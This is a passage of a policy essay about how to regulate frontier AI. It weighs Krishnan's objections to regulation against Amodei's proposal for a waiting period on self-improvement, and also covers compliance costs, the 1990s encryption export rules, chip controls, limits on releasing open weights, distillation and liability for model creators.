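On November 30, 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed a law that would deliberately slow developers. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) asks for risk assessments, outside testing, evaluators inside the companies and limits on the pace of development, though he rejects a complete pause. One limit would bar a developer, for perhaps 60 to 90 days, from using a much more capable new model to help improve future frontier models, and a government agency could extend that period.

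If the wait applied once a year, it would take up 16% to 25% of the year, though researchers could keep working with older models in the meantime. This figure is not directly comparable with Alexander's 1–2%, which is a share of training costs. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, used a forecasting model to estimate the effect of a wait that began in January 2027 and covered every incremental improvement. In the model, the wait delayed the full automation of AI research by about two months, and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by about three and a half to five months. By contrast, a six-week delay to one pretraining run put off dangerous capabilities by only two or three days. These medians are very uncertain, but they suggest that Krishnan is right to distrust simple percentages, because a delay can set progress back by more than its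 own length or by much less, depending on what it holds up.

Krishnan counts lost speed against a rule, but Amodei considers it the benefit. Coordination friction is therefore an objection to the waiting period only if the extra time isn't worth having. Krishnan might well say it isn't, since he gives little weight to self-improvement that happens without "human intervention and time to adjust". But Amodei wants the wait to make sure people get that time.

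Anthropic has started with a shorter wait of 14 days. It also moved the pretraining of its next model from November to January, a delay of at least six weeks. Amodei called that "very substantial" when American rivals are rarely more than a few months apart. Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic's next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit*, reports that more than 100 staff, including several senior leaders of capabilities research, are moving to alignment, security and safeguards work. This is good evidence that serious safety work takes people and time away from development and can cost far more than $25 million. But Anthropic chose these measures and can change them, so they aren't evidence of the cost of complying with rules.

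The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI* (2026) describes the gap between a 14-day wait and the recommended 60 to 90 days as a sign of commercial pressure. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, calculates that a 14-day wait for each of six generations of models would add up to only 84 days, and wants Anthropic to stop regardless of what its rivals do. A law would be easier on Anthropic than a voluntary wait of the same length because it would also hold back its American competitors, though not its Chinese ones.

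The proposal is harder to reconcile with open weights. Once a developer publishes a model's weights, anyone can use the model for AI research the same day, so a waiting period would have little effect unless the developer also kept the weights private until the period ended.

The plan goes well beyond the "another 1%" that Alexander expected from the next round. Parekh (2026), in *AI: Pacing 2.0, and Who Writes the AI Rules in 2027*, notes that an agency could block a training run if it judged the model too capable for its safeguards, and calls this close to a license to train. Demands have grown within a year, consistent with Krishnan's ratchet, though AI has also advanced a great deal in that time. The power to stop a model can also hurt developers more than paperwork does. In June 2026, according to Parekh's *'All Together Now' in AI*, the US government took Anthropic's best models off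 the market for twenty days. Amodei asks for a defined administrative process to prevent arbitrary decisions.

Amodei would keep the patchwork of state laws. In passages quoted in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026), he says a federal law should mainly set minimum requirements that states can exceed in most areas, and that complying with it should not protect companies from liability. Mowshowitz agrees about frontier models but thinks federal law could override state laws on matters such as deepfakes and content labels. That would address part of Krishnan's complaint without weakening frontier safety rules.

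### Large and small developers

Fixed costs weigh most on small developers. Alexander's $25 million is 0.1% of a $25 billion training run but 25% of a $100 million one. A smaller company might get by with fewer tests, but it would still have to read the law, keep records and write reports.

*Computational Compliance for AI Regulation* (2026) cites estimates that the EU's AI Act could account for up to 17% of the cost of an AI system, or as much as €400,000 for some types. The 17% estimate dates from 2021, three years before the EU adopted the Act. For *Why New York's New AI Legislation Is Problematic*, Rinehart (2025) asked several language models how long a frontier company would need to comply with the RAISE Act as it stood in June 2025. Their estimates ranged from 1,070 to 2,810 hours in the first year and from 280 to 1,600 in each later year. Even if lawyers did all the work at $100.61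 an hour, the wage in an official Californian estimate, the first year would cost at most about $283,000. Although Rinehart is a critic of the law, this is far below the $25 million that Alexander, who defends such laws, allowed for testing. Both figures are estimates, and hours of paperwork would not capture the friction Krishnan describes.

In *How much might AI legislation cost in the US?*, Rinehart (2025) looked at the cost of California's new privacy rules to ordinary businesses. Officials expected a risk assessment to take 120 hours and cost $6,768, while a small firm that had to hire an outside consultant might pay $17,760. Jordan Crenshaw of the US Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby, puts the yearly cost of the state's privacy, cybersecurity and related rules at nearly $16,000 for each small Californian business. These rules mostly concern personal data, so the figures are of little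 use for estimating what it costs to build a frontier model safely.

Researchers have measured the effects of an older privacy law, the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR). *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) reviews their studies. One found that the law reduced technology companies' profits by 2.1%. Another found that firms stored 26% less data, but that their production costs rose by only 0.1% to 0.6%. According to the review, the most robust result is that small firms bore the cost while large ones gained from the market concentration that followed. This supports Krishnan's description of regulation as a moat for established companies, even though the average cost was small.

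How much safety rules favor large companies depends partly on how the rules are written. The GDPR covers firms of all sizes, whereas SB 53 and the RAISE Act target the biggest developers. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* recommends keeping the heaviest duties for the largest companies, and *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) suggests that a threshold based on staff or revenue could shield startups. AI may also reduce the burden on small companies. On the podcast *Scaling Laws*, Rozenshtein, O'Keefe and Frazier (2026) discuss the argument that AI can automate much compliance work, which would be most valuable to companies without a legal department.

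Open-weight models complicate these exemptions. According to Rinehart, the June 2025 version of the RAISE Act also covered models built from expensive models. A volunteer who spent a few hundred dollars fine-tuning a large open model might then have had to meet requirements meant for the company that trained it. A threshold based on the developer's own size or spending would exempt the volunteer.

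## Earlier technology controls and limits on releasing models

In *Governing AGI*, Krishnan argues that the US government has a poor record of regulating technology. His main examples are the 1990s limits on exporting encryption, the Biden administration's rules for AI models, and the controls on AI chips. These examples are less alike than he suggests, because chips, unlike software, can't be copied almost for free.

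### 40-bit encryption

Encryption scrambles a message with a secret number called a key. An eavesdropper without the key can try every possible one, so longer keys are safer. A 40-bit key has 2^40 possible values, or about 1.1 trillion. A computer that tries a billion keys a second would try them all in 18 minutes, but would need about 10^22 years for a 128-bit key.

Until 1996 the US government classed encryption products as munitions, and it usually refused export licenses for keys longer than 40 bits. Putting such software on the internet counted as exporting it. Kehl, Wilson and Bankston (2015), in *Doomed to Repeat History*, describe how the engineer Phil Karn asked to export a cryptography book and a disk containing the same code. The State Department let him export the book freely but restricted the disk.

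Krishnan writes that companies balked at maintaining separate American and international versions, so the weaker international version became the global default and undermined security even in the United States. Kehl and colleagues agree that two versions were too expensive for many companies, and *A Milestone in Encryption Control* finds that manufacturers often made only the weaker one. Some large companies made both. Microsoft (1996) offered a 128-bit version of its Internet Explorer browser to Americans who filled in an online affidavit, but the standard version used 40-bit encryption both in the United States and abroad.

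Surveys of websites show that "global default" is roughly right for the 1990s, though a substantial minority of sites supported strong encryption. An early survey by the internet consultancy Netcraft found that about one in three sites run by non-American companies could use 128-bit encryption. According to InternetNews' *Netcraft Survey Analyzes Use of Encrypted Transactions*, this suggested that the export rules had done little to inconvenience foreign businesses, but about two in three sites still could not use it. Netcraft's *Most sites ready for SSL progress* reports that more than 40% of sites outside the United States still offered only weak encryption in January 2000.

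The harm was also greater abroad than at home. In March 2002 (Leyden 2002, *Weak crypto casts shadow over ecommerce*), Netcraft examined the keys that servers use to prove their identity. It found them too short on 15% of American sites, 27% of British ones and 41% of French ones (*Crypto regulations cast long shadow*), though France had also imposed its own restrictions on cryptography. So the American rules probably slowed the spread of strong encryption abroad for some years, as intended, but they could not stop it. By June 1999, more than 500 foreign companies in nearly 70 countries were making or distributing encryption products that were, on average, about as good as American ones. The White House dropped almost all the limits on retail products that September.

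The weak encryption remained in use after the rules ended because many servers kept an "export-grade" mode so that old foreign browsers could still connect. In 2015 researchers found two ways to exploit this mode. In one, the FREAK attack, an attacker who controls the connection between a browser and a website asks the site for a weak 512-bit key, and a bug makes the browser accept it. The attacker then factors the key, which took about 7.5 hours and $104 of rented computing. Many servers reused one key until they restarted, so factoring it could expose many visitors' connections. Cryptography Engineering's *Attack of the week* (2015) reports that 36.7% of 14 million sites still supported the weak keys, including the site of the National Security Agency, which had wanted the limits.

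The second attack, Logjam, exploited a flaw in the protocol itself. Adrian, Bhargavan and colleagues found in *Imperfect Forward Secrecy* that 8.4% of the encrypted sites among the million most popular were vulnerable. Most of these sites used one of two prime numbers, so after a week of preparation for each prime, the researchers could break a connection in about a minute.

The export rules on encryption are Krishnan's best precedent, and they are closer to open weights than he says, since both cases involve a government trying to stop people from publishing a file. But a good programmer abroad could rewrite an encryption program from published descriptions, while recreating a frontier model takes a great deal of computing power. The export rules also made ordinary users less safe by weakening a tool that protected them. Withholding a model's weights deprives people of a useful tool, including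 for defense, but doesn't make the software they already have less secure.

### The 2023 executive order

Krishnan's second example is the set of AI policies that began in 2022, which he says relied on "crude thresholds and onerous paperwork". The best-known threshold came from President Joe Biden's *Executive Order 14110* (2023), issued on October 30. It applied to models trained with more than 10^26 operations, or 10^23 if the training data were mainly biological sequences. Performing 10^26 operations would take 25,000 Nvidia H100 chips nearly four months at 40% of their peak speed.

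A company training such a model had to tell the government about it, including how it protected the weights and how the model performed in safety tests. The company did not need permission to train or release the model. On open weights, the order called only for a study of the risks and benefits.

Krishnan says that developers have since "zoomed by" the threshold. They have, but it was meant to identify models that the government should know about, not to prevent their development, so passing it isn't a failure in itself. *The role of compute thresholds for AI governance* defends thresholds for this limited purpose, since training computation roughly tracks performance and can trigger a duty to report or test.

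Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI development, projected that about ten models would exceed the threshold of 10^26 operations by 2026 and more than 200 by 2030. A government office could probably read reports on ten models, but for 200 it would need more staff or a higher threshold. Krishnan is right that the number would become outdated. There was little time to see how the reporting worked, though, because President Trump rescinded the order on January 20, 2025.

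A related order that Trump issued in June 2026 lets developers volunteer to give the government access to their most advanced models for up to 30 days before other trusted partners get them, according to its Federal Register text. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* describes this as stopping short of licensing. But that same month, the government used a stronger power to take Anthropic's best models off the market. According to the newsletter ChinaTalk, a private letter from the Commerce Department restricting foreign access took the leading model offline within a day. Such a letter could not have withdrawn a model whose weights were already published.

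### Chip controls

Krishnan is less critical of the chip controls. By his account, they began with a 2018 law that gave the US government permanent authority over chip exports. In October 2022 the Biden administration banned sales to China of high-performance chips and some of the tools for making them, and in 2023 the Netherlands and Japan agreed to restrict equipment as well. The ban expanded in December 2024 to cover high-bandwidth memory. A January 2025 framework would have required licenses to export advanced chips to most of the world and to export the weights of the most advanced closed models. It exempted open weights. The Trump administration withdrew the framework.

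Krishnan says these controls partially worked. He cites a claim that Huawei's chips were about four years behind Nvidia's, but notes that in March 2025 the Chinese AI executive Kai-Fu Lee put Chinese models only three months behind American ones. In his reply to Scott Alexander, Krishnan calls chip embargoes "probably good, even though it helps Huawei".

The best recent evidence in favor of the embargoes is the difference in data center size. In November 2026, Epoch AI estimated in *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap* that one of China's largest AI data centers had about 7% of the computing capacity of the world's largest, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee. This compares single sites rather than national totals, and China might spread its chips over more sites. But China has plenty of electricity, and Epoch AI attributes the gap to Huawei making far fewer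 chips than Nvidia and to Huawei's chips using more energy.

The large gap in chips has produced only a small gap in models, which is harder to explain. Brookings' *DeepSeek shows the limits of US export controls on AI chips* (2025) suggests that scarcity pushed Chinese engineers to use computing power more efficiently, and that the controls may even have sped up China's progress. Krishnan's DeepSeek column similarly argues that a strong model needs little capital and hardware. The usual evidence is DeepSeek's report that it trained a GPT-4-level model for $5.6 million. But that figure leaves out the cost of earlier research and experiments, and DeepSeek published its methods, so a company with 14 times the chips can use them as well. RAND's *DeepSeek's Lesson* (2025) therefore rejects the conclusion that the controls backfired. Krishnan himself mentions that DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng,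 has called access to more chips his biggest barrier, which suggests that cutting-edge chips still matter a good deal.

Krishnan's approval of embargoes also limits his case for decentralization. With an embargo, a government decides who may build the strongest systems, and the policy works by reducing the number of developers in China who can build them. He could reply that many developers would still be able to do so in America and allied countries. He also doubts how long an embargo will remain effective. Running a model doesn't always require the newest chips, so China's older chips will become more useful as more computing goes to using models and less to training them. He writes that control over hardware can work but means becoming "far more draconian than we would like to be".

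### Drugs and nuclear material

People who want stricter control of AI tend to choose other precedents. One is drug approval, which Gary Marcus recommended to the Senate in 2023. An American company can't sell a new drug until it has tested the drug on people and the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has accepted the results. This makes companies produce evidence that they might not otherwise pay for, and the FDA makes its decision before the drug can harm the public.

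Daniel Carpenter, a political scientist who has written a history of the FDA, and Carson Ezell conclude in *An FDA for AI?* (2024) that simply copying drug approval would work badly for frontier AI. A drug is a definite substance, but it is hard to say what the regulated product is when a company keeps changing its model and others build it into their own software. Regulators also know roughly what kinds of harm a drug can do, whereas with AI they may not know what to test for. And a drug mostly harms the person who takes it, while harm from AI can spread. Carpenter and Ezell think better tests and experience with other kinds of AI rules could solve some of these problems.

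Open weights make the first difficulty worse, because anyone can retrain an open model after it passes its tests, while a drug stays the same after approval. But nobody can recall released weights the way the FDA can order a bad drug off the shelves, so the case for testing before release is stronger for open models than for most products. Krishnan accepts such testing, so he and the advocates of drug-style approval disagree about whether a regulator should be able to block a release.

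The other precedent is the control of nuclear material. A bomb needs enriched uranium or plutonium, which is scarce, hard to make, and can be weighed and accounted for by inspectors. Model weights have none of these properties, but AI chips have some, since they are physical objects and very few companies can make the best ones. In Astral Codex Ten's *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State*, Scott Alexander argues that governments could regulate these chips without also regulating phones or laptops, because one H100 costs about $40,000. Connecting many ordinary computers is a poor substitute, since the largest successful training run of that kind has reached only about 0.1% of the scale of a frontier model.

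The nuclear comparison supports controls on training, and Krishnan already accepts one such control. It gives much less support to controls on weights, because anyone who has a model's weights can copy them and send them to others online, which is impossible with plutonium.

### What a limit on releases would do now

A country's limit on open weights would do the most good if the strongest open models were made there. In 2023, many of them came from the United States, with Meta's Llama the best-known example. The leading open models are now Chinese. Epoch AI (2026) writes that in 2025, Chinese open-weight models such as DeepSeek's R1 were closing in on American models released only months before. By July 2026, with Kimi K3, estimates of the gap ranged from a few quarters to almost nothing.

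If Congress banned American companies from publishing weights tomorrow, people everywhere could still download Kimi K3. Misuse that needs a model of about that strength would be no harder than before, so the marginal risk of an American model at the same level is small. LawAI's *How to Make an AI Deal With China* similarly argues that if development were paused, the danger might just come from Chinese models instead. It concludes that any practical plan to slow AI needs a policy on China, and describes two proposals: holding back Chinese developers or making a deal with them.

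A ban would also have drawbacks. Xu, in *Banning Open Source AI Would Be A Mistake*, an op-ed he co-wrote in June 2026, warns that it would push the rest of the world toward Chinese models, which many American startups already use. Ramaswamy and Perault (2026), in *Asserting American Leadership in Open Source AI*, add that whoever supplies the models that others build on will supply the infrastructure of the world's AI. They write for the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, which invests in AI startups and gains if they can get good models cheaply. That is a reason to check their claims, but it doesn't make the point about Chinese models wrong.

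Xu is less convincing on security, where he repeats the programmers' saying that "given enough eyeballs, all bugs are shallow". The FREAK bug survived until 2015 in programs including OpenSSL, which much of the internet relied on, even though OpenSSL's code was public all along. Weights are harder to inspect than code, since nobody can read billions of numbers and tell how the model will behave.

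However, the argument from Chinese models applies only to models about as good as those already available, not to one well ahead of them, as Mythos Preview was in computer security. A narrower rule could make developers delay releasing weights only for models far better than the best open one. It wouldn't affect most open developers, and each delay would end as other models caught up. Somebody would still have to measure how far ahead a model is, and the delay would last only months.

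Developers can also choose options between publishing everything and publishing nothing. Nobel, Rozenshtein and Sharma (2026) argue that policymakers have inherited a false division between "open" and "closed" from open-source software. A developer might, for example, give weights to universities and security teams before releasing them to the public, or publish a model's training data but not its weights.

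### Distillation

How long a delay would last depends partly on how Chinese developers have kept up. One method is distillation, which means training a model on a stronger model's answers. The developer has to be able to ask the stronger model a great many questions, but doesn't need its weights. The National Security Policy Center's *Beyond Export Controls* (2025) says DeepSeek used distillation to get around the limits on its hardware.

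On September 8, 2026, three US security agencies accused six Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba, of distilling American models on an "industrial scale" (The Next Web, *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms*, 2026). Distillation is common and not in itself illegal, but OpenAI and Anthropic forbid customers to use it to build competing models. *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals* (Reuters, 2026) quotes an unnamed American official who says Washington considers distillation the main reason the gap between Chinese and American AI has narrowed. Two people familiar with Chinese developers told Reuters that it was one factor among several.

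In late 2025 Krishnan wrote that industrial espionage and stolen weights definitely did not seem to be driving Chinese innovation. The accusations of distillation don't directly contradict him, since distillation involves neither. But if the official is right, the Chinese models are weaker evidence for his view that many developers can reach the frontier independently, because some of these models reached it by training on the outputs of leading models.

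The copying went through closed products, so a ban on open weights would not have prevented it. But if American companies managed to block distillation and the open models then fell further behind, withholding American weights would keep a capability out of circulation for longer, which would weaken the case against limiting releases.

### Savings from open models

*The Latent Role of Open Models in the AI Economy* (2025), by Frank Nagle and Daniel Yue, provides the main estimate of what open models are worth to users. It uses data from OpenRouter, a service that lets developers reach many models through one account. Closed models handled about 80% of the usage there, though they cost about six times as much as open models on average. Nagle and Yue calculated that average prices would fall by more than 70% if people who used a closed model switched to an open one whenever it was both cheaper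 and better on benchmarks. Extending this to the whole market, they estimated savings of $24.8 billion for 2025.

The $24.8 billion figure is the amount users could have saved in a year by switching to open models but didn't. It excludes what they already saved by using open models, and any savings from open models pushing down the prices of closed ones. It also assumes that OpenRouter's customers, who can change models easily, resemble other users. Some people may have had good reasons to stay with closed models, such as reliability or a support contract, which benchmarks don't measure. The study is good evidence that open models offer cheap alternatives, but a ban on them would not take away $24.8 billion a year in current savings.

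### Liability

Krishnan does not settle how far creators of AI models, including open ones, should be liable for what their models do. Volunteers and small companies may stop publishing models if they have to pay for every harm, but if creators never pay, the people harmed may get nothing, because whoever misused the model could be anonymous or have no money.

In a passage quoted by Willison (2024), Jeremy Howard of fast.ai warns that liability for the creators of general-purpose models would leave only big businesses with large legal teams able to make them. He would instead regulate risky applications in areas such as healthcare and criminal justice. Krishnan gives California similar advice. This approach works well when a hospital or a bank is using the model, since a court can find them.

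In *Open Source AI, Open Liability AI*, Choi rejects special treatment for openness. He traces such treatment to a doctrine that once protected charities from lawsuits but that courts have since discredited. A charity that serves spoiled food can't defend itself by saying the meal was free, and on this view a company that gives away a dangerous model can't use that defense either.

Some AI safety researchers want to go further and impose strict liability, under which developers pay for harm even if they took every reasonable precaution. The Legal Priorities Project, a legal research group, recommended this to the US Senate for attacks on critical infrastructure and for malicious use of open-sourced weights. The rule would give developers a strong reason to be careful about what they publish. But it would also make them pay for harm done with versions that others deliberately altered, and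 few could insure against that.

Ramakrishnan (2026) argues that frontier AI urgently needs oversight by the government or neutral experts before harm occurs. Lawsuits come afterwards, and no developer could pay for a catastrophe that killed millions of people. For smaller harms, an ordinary negligence rule seems to fit best with the rest of Krishnan's position. A creator who skipped the usual tests or ignored the results would be liable for the harm that followed, as would someone who stripped out a model's safeguards. A volunteer who took reasonable care would not be liable for what a stranger did with the model. Krishnan hasn't said whether he would accept such a rule.
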